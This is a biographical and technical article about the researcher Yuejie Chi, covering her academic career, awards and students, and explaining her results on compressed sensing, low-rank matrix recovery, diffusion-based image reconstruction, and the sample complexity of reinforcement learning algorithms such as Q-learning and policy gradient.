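# Yuejie Chi: career and research in signal processing, reinforcement learning and AI alignment

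## Career from Tsinghua and Princeton to Carnegie Mellon and Yale

Yuejie Chi trained as an electrical engineer and works on the mathematical theory of statistics, signal processing and machine learning. According to her home page, she has held the Charles C. and Dorothea S. Dilley chair in Yale University's Department of Statistics and Data Science since July 2025, and she has a second appointment in Computer Science. She also belongs to three Yale centers: the Institute for Foundations of Data Science, the Wu Tsai Institute, which studies human cognition, and the Center for Algorithms, Data, and Market Design. Much of her work consists of proofs about how well an algorithm performs and how much data it needs. Early on she studied algorithms that reconstruct images and radar signals, later ones that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and more recently some that train language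 models on people's preferences.

### Studies and first papers

Chi earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2007, then a master's in 2009 and a doctorate in 2012 in the same subject from Princeton, according to Chi's *Brief bio for talks*. Robert Calderbank, a mathematician known for his work on error-correcting codes, supervised Chi's dissertation, *Exploitation of Geometry in Signal Processing and Sensing*.

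"Geometry" here refers to the shape formed by the data. A recording made of a thousand measurements is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, but the recordings that occur in practice tend to lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions. In *Signal Processing under Geometric Constraints*, Chi names sparsity, low rank and graphs as constraints of this kind, and hopes to use them to collect data with fewer resources and make better decisions. Of two papers she wrote with Calderbank around the time of the thesis, one uses such a structure and the other examines what happens when the assumed structure is slightly wrong.

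In 2013, Chi, Eldar and Calderbank published PETRELS, an algorithm that estimates an unknown subspace from data vectors that arrive one at a time with entries missing. The vectors all lie close to this subspace, which might have five dimensions inside a space of thousands. For each new vector, the algorithm first finds the combination of its current basis vectors that best fits the available entries. It then corrects the basis by least squares, giving progressively less weight to older data so that the estimate can follow a subspace that drifts. The correction splits into one small problem for each coordinate, and a computer can solve these in parallel. A short version of the paper won the best student paper award in 2012 at ICASSP, the large annual conference on signal processing.

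The other paper concerns compressed sensing, a technique that reconstructs a signal from far fewer measurements than its length. It works if the signal is sparse, meaning that only a few of its coefficients in some known basis differ from zero. A common choice of basis is a set of pure tones at evenly spaced frequencies, but the frequency of a real radar echo need not fall on that grid. If it falls halfway between two grid points, the two nearest coefficients hold only about 81% of the echo's energy and the rest spreads over all the others in slowly shrinking amounts, so even a single tone no longer looks sparse. Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010) found that this mismatch considerably degrades the performance of basis pursuit, a standard reconstruction method that picks, among all signals consistent with the measurements, the one whose coefficients have the smallest total magnitude. Chi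 says in *Inverse Problems and Super-Resolution Imaging* that a finer grid does not solve the problem, and her later work in this area treats frequency as continuous.

Chi published the journal version, *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*, in 2011 with Louis Scharf and Ali Pezeshki of Colorado State University and Calderbank, who was by then at Duke. The paper won Chi the 2013 Young Author Best Paper Award from the Signal Processing Society of the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical engineers, as Ohio State University announced in *Yuejie Chi's paper receives IEEE Young Author Award* (2013). The award is only for authors who were under 30 when they submitted the paper.

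### Ohio State, Carnegie Mellon and Yale

Chi joined Ohio State University in 2012 as an assistant professor in two departments, Electrical and Computer Engineering and Biomedical Informatics. Some of her work there was on single-molecule fluorescence microscopy, in which only some of the molecules in a sample light up in each frame. Each blurred image therefore comes from a sparse set of points, and an algorithm that uses this sparsity can locate the points more finely than the optics alone allow. Her group's reconstruction methods were about ten times faster than the best earlier ones. Jiaqing Huang, her first doctoral graduate, wrote a dissertation on the subject in 2016.

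The slides for Chi (2017), *Exploiting Geometry for High-Resolution Source Localization*, still listed her under both Ohio State departments in May 2017. Her first named chair at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began in 2018, so she moved between those dates. At Carnegie Mellon she was an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, with affiliations in the Machine Learning Department and in CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. She held the Robert E. Doherty Early Career Development Professorship from 2018 to 2020, according to the IEEE Information Theory Society. She later held the Sense of Wonder Group professorship, an endowed chair in AI systems, which she left for Yale. She has also been a visiting researcher at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's research laboratory.

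Chi collaborated with the statistician Yuxin Chen throughout these years. From July 2018 to October 2021 the two led a project for the US Army Research Office, with Chen, then at Princeton, as principal investigator and Chi as co-investigator. Ten doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers took part, according to the final report, Princeton University's *Nonconvex Information Processing for Heterogeneous and Distributed Data* (2021). Chen also co-authored many of Chi's later results.

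### Honors and service

Chi's early honors were mostly research grants. In 2015 she won young investigator awards from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) and the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Fifty-seven scientists and engineers shared the AFOSR money, according to Ohio State University's *ECE faculty member wins part of $16.6 million Air Force grant* (2015). ONR chose about three dozen winners from 383 proposals, according to Ohio State University's *Chi wins 2015 ONR Young Investigator Award* (2015), and it pays each of them annually for three years for work that may advance naval technology. In 2017 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave her a CAREER award, its grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching.

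The Navy's support led to the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which Chi received in 2019. *Faculty Earn Presidential Early Career Awards* (Opdyke, 2019) describes it as the US government's highest honor for researchers starting an independent career. Federal agencies nominate the candidates, and the White House considers their service to the community as well as their research. The Office of Naval Research sponsored twelve of the more than 300 recipients that year, and its *Young Guns* (2019) lists Chi's field as high-dimensional data analysis and statistical signal processing.

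Chi was also the first recipient of the Signal Processing Society's Early Career Technical Achievement Award, in the 2019 round. The IEEE Signal Processing Society (2020) gave it to her "for contributions to high-dimensional structured signal processing." The award, now named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, recognizes a body of early-career work rather than a single paper, according to the rules in IEEE Signal Processing Magazine's *SPS Fellows and Award Winners Recognized* (2021).

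The Information Theory Society named Chi its Goldsmith Lecturer for 2021. The lectureship funds an outstanding woman early in her career to teach at one of the society's schools for students and postdoctoral researchers, partly to make women more visible in a field with few of them. Andrea Goldsmith, who endowed it, had written a 2015 paper with Chi and Chen on estimating covariance matrices. Chi lectured at the first East Asian School of Information Theory, held online that August.

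In 2023 she became an IEEE Fellow, a grade given each year to at most one in a thousand of the institute's voting members, for work on "statistical signal processing with low-dimensional structures." In January 2024 she won the most recent of her main prizes, the *SIAG on Imaging Science Best Paper Prize*. The imaging science group of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) awards it every two years to the best recent paper on the mathematics and computation of imaging. Chi shared it with Cong Ma, Kaizheng Wang and Yuxin Chen for a paper on why plain gradient descent succeeds on certain problems without the safeguards that earlier theory required (Columbia IEOR, *IEOR Faculty and PhD Students Win Best Paper Awards*, 2024).

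Her honors from 2019 onward all cite work on signals, data analysis and imaging. None of the citations mentions reinforcement learning, although the Information Theory Society already counted it among her newest interests in 2021. This evidence suggests that her formal recognition rests on the first half of her research, so the honors are little guide to how her peers rate the second half.

Chi has been an associate editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, three IEEE journals (on information theory, signal processing, and pattern analysis and machine intelligence) and two applied mathematics journals, *Information and Inference* and the *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science*. In January 2024 she was program co-chair of the first Conference on Parsimony and Learning, in Hong Kong, according to Chi's *Group News*. Parsimony here is the principle that a good model should need few parameters.

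### The research group

Chi listed 13 doctoral alumni in *Group* by May 2026. Eight work at technology companies: two at Meta and one each at Google, Amazon, Microsoft Research, Samsung, Elon Musk's xAI, and Feedzai, a Portuguese AI firm. Two went to the trading firms Citadel Securities and XTX. Of the other three, Laixi Shi is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, Harlin Lee is an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina, and Vince Monardo is a lecturer at MIT. Chi's former postdoctoral researchers have more often stayed in academia, with three of the five holding faculty posts in Singapore, France and California.

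The group's research subject has shifted over time, as its dissertation titles show. Huang's dissertation on microscopy was followed by Yuanxin Li's on low-rank matrix recovery in 2018. Tian Tong's 2022 dissertation on fast gradient methods for matrices and tensors won the Signal Processing Society's dissertation award in 2024. Shi wrote on reinforcement learning in 2023, and the title of Shicong Cen's 2024 dissertation paired reinforcement learning with "AI alignment," the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Two of the three 2026 dissertations are about generative AI. One covers diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, and the other covers running large models efficiently.

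In 2026 the group had one postdoctoral researcher, whom Chi co-advises with Chen, and five doctoral students. The students all began between 2021 and 2023, before Chi moved to Yale, and each has at least one other adviser.

### How little data an algorithm can work with

In her work on both microscopes and language models, Chi asks how few measurements are enough and whether an algorithm can work with that few and still run in a reasonable time. She describes her aim as drawing usable information from large data sets in "sample-starved, resource-constrained" settings, where each measurement takes money, time or computing power.

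A few measurements can be enough to recover a signal or matrix if it has low-dimensional structure, meaning that a small set of numbers determines it even though the data look large. For example, a table of the ratings that a thousand viewers would give to a thousand films has a million entries. If five underlying tastes account for all the ratings, the table has rank five, and 9,975 numbers determine it, about 1% of the total. The known ratings then constrain the missing ones, so an algorithm may be able to work them out. Sparsity also reduces the number of unknowns, since a signal of a million values with only a hundred nonzero ones is determined by the positions and values of those hundred.

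Sample complexity is the number of data samples an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. For example, estimating a nearly fair coin's probability of heads with a typical error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 flips, and halving the error takes four times as many. Sample complexity results show how the need for data grows as the problem gets larger or the accuracy target stricter, and researchers can use them to compare two algorithms before running either.

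A cleverer method would not need fewer flips of the coin, apart from constant factors, because fewer flips do not carry enough information. A method is minimax optimal if, up to constants and logarithms, it needs no more samples than the best possible method needs on the hardest problem in the class. To prove this, one must show that the method succeeds with a certain number of samples and that every possible method fails on some problem with substantially fewer. In one of the Army project's results reported by Princeton University, Chen and three co-authors proved that two familiar methods for picking the top few items of a list from noisy comparisons between pairs are each minimax optimal. This guarantee covers the worst case, so another method may still do better on an easier problem.

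Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In a shop that stocks one product, for example, the state is the number of units on the shelf, and the action is the number that the shopkeeper orders. Customers then buy a random quantity, which moves the shop to a new state, and the day's profit is the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

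A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, it gives the probability of each answer to a prompt. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the shopkeeper can expect by following that policy from that state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. If γ is 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly matter. Theorists call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps in this case. The aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

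The learner does not know the probabilities in advance and has to estimate them from experience. With 100 stock levels and 10 order sizes, a full description of the shop takes 100,000 transition probabilities, but the long-run value of each order size at each stock level takes only 1,000 numbers. The shopkeeper needs only those 1,000 values to order well. Much of Chi's work on reinforcement learning concerns whether a learner can get them right with too little data to estimate the 100,000 probabilities accurately.

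## Recovering signals and matrices with simple nonconvex algorithms

### Frequencies between the grid points

When a signal contains frequencies that fall between grid points, their energy leaks into other coefficients. Chi's 2011 journal paper on basis mismatch bounds the resulting harm, and *Compressive Parameter Estimation* (Chi and Pezeshki, 2014) restates the theorem. Suppose the signal contains k tones, the grid has n points, and the mismatch puts at most a fraction β of the tones' total magnitude into any coefficient that should be zero. The coefficients outside the k largest then add up to at most (n − k)β times that total, and some mismatches reach this bound.

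Because n is large, even a small leak matters. If a single tone on a grid of 1,000 points leaks 1% of its magnitude into each of the other 999 coefficients, those coefficients together hold only about a tenth of the tone's energy, but their magnitudes add up to almost ten times the tone's own. Basis pursuit picks the candidate signal whose coefficients have the smallest total magnitude, so it may well return the wrong one.

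A finer grid reduces the leak but makes neighboring grid frequencies almost impossible to tell apart. Scharf, Pezeshki and two colleagues tested this in 2011 on 25 samples of two closely spaced tones. Finer grids brought the error closer to the theoretical minimum when the noise was strong, but further from it when the noise was weak. But Chi and Pezeshki also cite a 2013 proof by Tang, Bhaskar and Recht that, under mild conditions, the solutions converge to the solution without a grid as the grid gets finer.

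In 2013, Chen and Chi developed a method that does not assume the frequencies lie on a grid. They arranged the samples of the signal in a matrix whose rank equals the number of tones, r, and recovered the missing samples by completing the matrix. On the order of r log³ n randomly chosen samples are enough if the frequencies are not too close together. Chi worked on low-rank matrix problems for much of the next decade.

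### Two ways to complete a matrix

The table of ratings described earlier covers a thousand viewers and a thousand films, with five underlying tastes. In general, no practical algorithm can find the lowest-rank table that agrees with the known ratings. Convex relaxation replaces a hard problem like this one with a related problem in which every local minimum is a global minimum. Here it minimizes the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each taste, instead of the number of tastes.

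Convex relaxation has the advantage that its answer does not depend on a starting guess, and the user does not need to know the rank. Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht also proved in 2009 that it recovers a matrix exactly from a random sample of its entries if the matrix is incoherent, meaning that its information is spread over many rows and columns. Some condition like this is necessary because if a matrix had a single nonzero entry, a random sample would probably miss it.

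The drawback is the run time, which typically grows at least with the cube of the matrix dimension, according to Chi in *Nonconvex Statistical Learning and Estimation*. Doubling the number of viewers and films therefore multiplies the time by eight or more. A nonconvex method works on the original problem directly. It writes the table as a product LRᵀ, where L holds five numbers for each viewer and R five for each film, and uses gradient descent to adjust these 10,000 numbers until the product fits the known ratings. According to Chi, this takes no more than a multiple of the time and storage needed to read the data.

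But the squared error, as a function of L and R, is not convex. Gradient descent might stop at a poor solution, or overshoot if its steps are too long. Theorists therefore discarded measurements with too much influence, penalized large rows in L and R, or projected each new estimate back onto a permitted set. These safeguards added parameters to tune. For matrix completion, nobody had a guarantee for gradient descent without the safeguards.

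### Why plain gradient descent stays on course

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* that three well-known problems do not require the safeguards. The first author, Cong Ma, was then at Princeton and co-wrote many of the later low-rank papers with Chi. The 2017 paper later won Chi the SIAM prize.

Phase retrieval, the clearest of the three problems, is the task of finding a signal x of n numbers from m measurements yⱼ = (aⱼᵀx)², where the vectors aⱼ are random and known. Squaring removes the sign of each aⱼᵀx, much as an X-ray detector records the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Under earlier theory, the recommended step size for plain gradient descent was of order 1/n, which is tiny for long signals. But in simulations, Ma and colleagues used the same step size of 0.1 for signals of 20 to 1,000 numbers and reached a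 relative error of 10⁻⁵ within about 200 steps every time.

The algorithm starts from a spectral estimate. It averages the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, weighting each by its measurement yⱼ. A measurement tends to be large when aⱼ points along x, so the average is stretched in that direction. If x has length 1, the average approaches I + 2xxᵀ as the number of measurements grows. This matrix has eigenvalue 3 along x and 1 in every other direction, so the leading eigenvector of the average gives a rough estimate of x, up to its sign. For matrix completion, the corresponding step fills the unknown entries with zeros, rescales the matrix, and keeps its r strongest components.

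The curvature of the error surface limits how long the next steps can be. With about n log n measurements, the curvature near x is at least 1/2 in every direction, but at some points it is almost of order n, so only very short steps are safe there. At these points, the current error (the estimate minus x) is closely aligned with one of the vectors aⱼ, so a single measurement dominates. Where the error's overlap with every aⱼ is small, at most of order √(log n), the curvature is at most of order log n, and steps of order 1/log n are safe.

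A gradient step from a good point moves the estimate closer to x, but it could also turn the error toward one of the aⱼ. Older safeguards explicitly prevented this. The algorithm computes the estimate from all the measurements, including the one that uses aⱼ, so a proof that the safeguards are unnecessary cannot simply treat aⱼ as a random direction independent of the estimate.

The leave-one-out argument avoids this dependence by comparing the real run of the algorithm with a second run, used only in the proof, that omits one measurement, say the seventh. The second run does not depend on a₇, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the second run's error has little overlap with a₇. The real run uses only one more of the m measurements, so the two runs stay close together and the real error has little overlap with a₇ either. The same argument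 works for each of the other measurements, and induction extends it from one step of the algorithm to the next.

Gradient descent stays in the well-behaved region without an added safeguard, which is called implicit regularization. The table gives the resulting rates, up to constants, for reaching a relative error ε. The third problem, blind deconvolution, is to separate two mixed signals, such as a sharp image and the camera's blur, each described by K numbers.

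| Problem | Measurements needed | Steps in earlier theory, no safeguards | Steps in the new theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase retrieval | n log n | n log(1/ε) | log n · log(1/ε) |
| Matrix completion, rank r | nr³ times a power of log n | no guarantee | log(1/ε) |
| Blind deconvolution | K times a power of log m | no guarantee | log(1/ε) |

For a signal of 1,000 numbers, the new theory reduces a factor of 1,000 in the number of steps to about 7. In matrix completion with noise, the theorem also bounds the error of each entry separately, so a few ratings cannot be badly wrong while the average error is small.

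The required sample size includes a factor of r³, larger than the r² in earlier theory for gradient descent with projection, so it is near-optimal only when the rank is small. The larger factor may reflect a weakness of the proof more than of the algorithm. On 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of rank 10, plain gradient descent succeeded at almost the same sampling rates as the version with penalties, and projection did only slightly better. Chen, Chi, Jianqing Fan and Ma later proved that the spectral start is not essential in phase retrieval, since gradient descent from a random start needs only about log n + log(1/ε) steps.

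The theorem's assumption of random sampling is a more serious restriction. People choose which films to watch and rate, so real ratings are not a random sample of the table and the theorem does not cover them.

### Scaled gradient descent

The matrix completion theorem also assumes that the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, stays below a fixed constant. If κ is 100, the strongest taste in the ratings is 100 times as strong as the weakest. Gradient descent then converges slowly, because steps short enough for the strongest taste barely change the estimate of the weakest.

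Tong, Ma and Chi (2020), in *Accelerating Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Estimation via Scaled Gradient Descent*, proposed a remedy that became part of Tian Tong's prize-winning dissertation work with Chi. Write G and H for the gradients of the squared error with respect to L and R at step t, and η for the step size. The update is

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ − η G (RₜᵀRₜ)⁻¹

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − η H (LₜᵀLₜ)⁻¹

Without the two inverse matrices, this is plain gradient descent. The inverses lengthen the step in weak directions and shorten it in strong ones, so all the components converge at a similar speed. They take little computation because RᵀR and LᵀL have only r rows and columns. For the ratings, each step inverts two 5-by-5 matrices. Other researchers had already proposed such updates for matrix completion but had not proved that they converge to the right matrix.

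Plain and scaled gradient descent are easiest to compare when the whole matrix is known and the task is only to factor it. Near the solution, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the error by about 1 − 1/κ, while each step of scaled gradient descent multiplies it by at most 1 − 0.7η, whatever the value of κ. With κ = 100 and η = 0.5, these factors are 0.99 and 0.65, so cutting the error to a millionth takes about 1,375 plain steps but at most 33 scaled ones. With κ = 1,000, the plain method needs about 13,800 steps, while the bound for the scaled method is still 33. If only random measurements of the matrix are available, the guaranteed factor for the scaled method rises from 0.65 to 0.7, and the bound rises to 39 steps.

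Experiments by Tong and colleagues support this. They ran both methods on four kinds of problem with condition numbers κ from 1 to 20. The scaled method converged at nearly the same rate for every κ, while the plain method slowed as κ grew. At κ = 1 the two were equally fast. With noisy data both methods reached the same final accuracy, so scaling improved only the speed.

The proofs again assume random measurements, a known rank and, for matrix completion and data with gross errors, an incoherent matrix. The condition number κ still affects how much data is needed. With random Gaussian measurements, the basic theorem requires on the order of nr²κ² of them. For rank 5 and κ = 100 that is 250,000n, ignoring constants, which exceeds the n² entries of the matrix unless n is above 250,000. The theorem is therefore of little use for matrices of ordinary size in the example where the speedup looks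 best. The factor κ² comes from the spectral start rather than the scaled steps, and a start that takes more computation reduces the requirement to order nr, which is the least possible.

In practice the rank is rarely known. A user can give L and R more columns than necessary to be safe, but then RᵀR and LᵀL become nearly singular and their inverses become very large. In *The Power of Preconditioning in Overparameterized Low-Rank Matrix Sensing*, Xu, Shen, Chi and Ma (2023) add a small constant λ to the diagonals of these matrices before inverting them. Their proof follows the algorithm through three phases. At first it behaves roughly like power iteration, a standard method for finding the dominant directions of a matrix. The true components then grow exponentially, and finally the estimate converges as it does when the rank is known. The theory also covers noise and matrices that are only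 approximately low-rank. The overview by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Provably Accelerating Ill-Conditioned Low-rank Estimation via Scaled Gradient Descent, Even with Overparameterization*, extends the approach to tensors, which are tables with three or more dimensions.

Rescaling the gradient in this way is a form of preconditioning. A recent preprint by Chi, Chen and two others studies the benefits of preconditioning in Muon, a method for training neural networks.

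### A nonconvex proof for the convex method

Chi has also worked on convex methods. When the known entries contain random noise, convex relaxation does well in practice, but for years the theory guaranteed much less than users observed. In *Noisy Matrix Completion* (2019), Chen, Chi, Fan, Ma and Yuling Yan narrowed this gap by using the nonconvex problem in their analysis. The paper appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization* in 2020.

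The sum of the singular values of a matrix equals the smallest value of half the sum of the squared entries of L and R, over all pairs with LRᵀ equal to that matrix. The convex problem therefore has a nonconvex counterpart that penalizes this sum of squares instead. Chi and her coauthors showed that a point where the gradient of this counterpart almost vanishes lies extremely close to the convex solution. A leave-one-out analysis can supply error bounds for the nonconvex estimate, and these bounds then hold for the convex solution too, even if nobody runs the nonconvex algorithm.

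Under the theorem's assumptions, the two approaches give almost the same answer. A user with a small matrix can therefore use the convex method and avoid choosing a rank, while a user with a very large one can use gradient descent without losing accuracy.

### From low rank to learned priors

Researchers specify low rank and sparsity as assumptions in advance, but photographs and microscope images have more structure than either assumption can express. A generative model can learn some of that structure from examples. Chi presented this approach as a continuation of the earlier work in two 2024 talks with "From Low-rank to Diffusion Models" in their titles. A diffusion model trained to remove noise from images also learns which images are plausible. It can then serve the same purpose as low rank in matrix completion, by favoring plausible images among the many that fit incomplete measurements.

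Xu and Chi (2024), in *Provably Robust Score-Based Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction*, use a diffusion model in this way. "Plug-and-play" means that the same trained model can be used with different measuring devices. The algorithm alternates between drawing an image that agrees with the measurements and using the diffusion model to draw a more plausible image near it. The output is a random sample from the images that remain possible, so repeated runs can show how much uncertainty the measurements leave. Xu and Chi prove that the samples follow the correct distribution in the limit and bound the error for a finite number of steps. These guarantees differ in kind from those for low-rank matrices because they do not cover whether the training images resemble the object under the microscope.

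Materials science is the main application so far. Electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD) maps the orientation of the crystals in a metal by slowly scanning an electron beam across it point by point. In 2023 Chi's group published a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to make EBSD data collection faster and more robust. A 2025 conference paper led by Timofey Efimov used multimodal diffusion models, which learn from several kinds of image at once, so that information from one kind can speed up the acquisition of another. A newer preprint, for which Chi lists Harry Dong as first author, pairs low-resolution EBSD maps with polarized-light images of the same material and uses each to improve the other.

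## How much data reinforcement learning needs

Gradient descent for low-rank matrices needs fewer safeguards than earlier theory had assumed. Chi and her co-authors examine standard reinforcement learning algorithms in the same way. They ask whether the plain version of each one already learns as fast as possible and, if not, what has to change, and the answer differs by algorithm.

### The collaborators

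Chi wrote most of this theory with five people. Chen has been a full professor of statistics and data science at the University of Pennsylvania since July 2025, and Yuting Wei works in the same department. Both co-wrote all six of the main papers in this section. Gen Li is first author of four of them and co-author of a fifth. Li was a postdoctoral researcher with Chen from 2021 to 2023 and is now on the statistics faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

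The other two were Chi's doctoral students. Shicong Cen led the group's work on natural policy gradient, which was a finalist for a 2021 student paper prize from INFORMS, the operations research society. According to Chi, Cen now works at XTX. Laixi Shi, the assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, led the paper on changed environments and co-wrote the one on fixed datasets.

Chi has also written several papers on diffusion models with Chen, Li and Wei, and has worked on algorithms for competitive games with Cen and Wei. Two overviews collect the reinforcement learning results. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) is a tutorial. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a longer monograph with full proofs, and its six authors include Li and Wei.

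### Planning in an estimated model

In the earlier example of a shop with 100 stock levels and 10 order sizes, a model-based learner estimates 100,000 transition probabilities, then computes the best policy under those estimates. A model-free learner estimates only the long-run values of the 1,000 state-action pairs, so one might expect it to need less data.

The comparison is cleanest when both learners have a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair, as often as they query it. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a policy's value is at most the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

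Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a model-based learner finds a policy within ε of the best one, from every starting state, with a total number of samples of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²).

Azar and colleagues had shown in 2013 that no method can use fewer samples on the hardest problems, so model-based planning is minimax optimal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million samples for the shop, with γ = 0.9 and an error of 1.

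Earlier proofs reached the same rate, but they applied only when the learner had at least 1/(1−γ)² samples of each pair, or 100 in the shop. The new proof lowers this minimum to 1/(1−γ), or 10, below which no method can reliably beat a random guess.

The newly covered range includes cases where the estimated model is mostly wrong. With 40 samples of each pair, the shopkeeper has 40,000 observations to estimate 100,000 probabilities, so most of the estimates will be poor. The formula still gives a loss of only about 5 out of a possible 10. The shopkeeper can order sensibly without an accurate model because errors in individual probabilities partly cancel when the planner averages over next states.

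As in the matrix completion proof, Li and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument, comparing the estimated model with versions that ignore the samples from one pair. This works only if the best policy in the estimated model is clearly better than the second best, because otherwise a small change in the data could switch the choice. They therefore add a tiny random amount to each reward before planning, which breaks near-ties and requires no new samples. Another version leaves the rewards unchanged and accepts actions that are almost the best.

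### Why plain Q-learning needs more

Q-learning is the most widely used model-free method for estimating these values. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After a sample with reward r and next state s′, it updates the estimate with a step size η:

Q(s, a) ← (1−η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The trouble comes from the maximum, which picks the action a′ that currently looks best in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 7.5, and the current estimates are 7 and 8. The maximum is 8, which is too high, and it is still 8 if the errors are reversed. Noise therefore raises the estimate on average, and the next update passes the excess on to earlier states.

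Practitioners had long known about this over-estimation, but its cost in data was unclear. The best guarantees for Q-learning grew with the fifth power of the effective horizon, and experiments by the statistician Martin Wainwright suggested that the true power was at least four. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled the question. They proved that Q-learning succeeds with on the order of

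SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples for errors up to 1, and that in the worst case it cannot manage with fewer. In the shop this is 10 million samples, ten times as many as for the model-based learner. The extra factor is 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 it would be 100.

The hard case has only four states. In one of them, the learner has two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually returns to the same state, but sometimes leads to a dead end that gives no reward. With γ = 0.9 both actions have a value of exactly 7.5, but Q-learning over-estimates it, which slows learning. The proof shows that adjusting the step size does not help, whether the steps are constant or shrink on the usual schedule. If they are too large or too small, Q-learning does badly in another of the four states. When there is only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same paper proves that Q-learning is then minimax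 optimal.

The Q-learning bound is on the error in the estimated values, while the planning bound is on the reward lost by following the chosen policy. The comparison is still fair because Azar and colleagues had already proved the cubic rate for model-based value estimates with errors up to 1.

Model-free learning can remove the extra factor through variance reduction. The learner first uses a large batch of samples to estimate the update accurately for one fixed set of values. It then uses small batches only to estimate how the update changes as the values move away from that set. These changes are small, so estimating them is less noisy than estimating the whole update again. Wainwright proved in 2019 that Q-learning with variance reduction is minimax optimal for errors up to 1. Li, Wei, Chi and two co-authors then extended the approach to data from a single continuous run of decisions.

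| Method | Order of total samples | Shop, γ = 0.9, error 1 | Fewest samples per pair that the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based planning | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million | 10 |
| Plain Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million | 1,000 |

The last column shows where model-based learning keeps an advantage. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still unknown whether a model-free method can be optimal with very little data while using less memory than a model-based one. Memory matters for large problems, and so does being able to reuse a model. A shopkeeper who has one can plan for new prices without collecting more data.

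### Two kinds of policy gradient

A third approach adjusts the policy itself by gradient ascent on its value. The usual softmax policy gives each action a in state s a score θ(s, a) and chooses it with probability proportional to exp θ(s, a). The value is not a concave function of the scores, so, as in matrix completion, gradient ascent has no obvious guarantee of finding the maximum. Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy, but they gave no bound on how long this takes.

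Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that the wait can be absurdly long. For some problems the number of steps is at least of order

(1/η) · S^(2^(c/(1−γ))),

where c is a fixed constant. This is how long the algorithm takes just to bring the average gap in value below 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. It has every advantage in this example: it computes gradients exactly, starts with all actions equally likely, and gives every state equal weight. More data would therefore not help.

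The cause is the gradient, which changes an action's score in proportion to its advantage (how much better than average it is) multiplied by its current probability. If a good action has a probability of 0.001, its score rises a thousand times more slowly than its advantage alone would imply. Li and colleagues arranged states in a chain where the right action at a later state looks inferior until the algorithm has learned enough at earlier ones. In the meantime the action's probability shrinks, so the algorithm needs even longer to recover. Ignoring constants, the time to learn each state is at least the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If an early state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

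The example is extreme, since the theorem applies only when γ is above 0.96 and the number of states is of order (1−γ)⁻⁶, which is already about 244 million at γ = 0.96. It rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence but does not show that softmax policy gradient is slow on typical problems.

Natural policy gradient avoids the bottleneck by preconditioning, much as scaled gradient descent does for matrices. It multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each score affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, the update to an action's score is then no longer scaled by the action's probability, so the score of a rare good action rises as quickly as that of an equally good common one. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a large enough step size, the error after T steps is at most of order 1/((1−γ)²T), regardless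 of the number of states.

Cen, Chen Cheng, Chen, Wei and Chi made convergence even faster in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2022). Entropy regularization adds a bonus, weighted by τ, for choosing actions randomly. With the largest step size their theorem allows, (1−γ)/τ, each step multiplies the bound on the remaining error by γ. The bonus also makes the best policy somewhat random, which lowers its value by at most τ log A/(1−γ).

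For the shop, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues guarantees an error of 0.1 after about 1,000 steps without entropy, and 0.001 after about 100,000. With entropy and a suitably small τ, the same errors are guaranteed after 78 and 121 steps. Both calculations assume that the algorithm has the exact value of every action under its current policy. In practice it has to estimate these values from data, so 121 steps may still require many samples.

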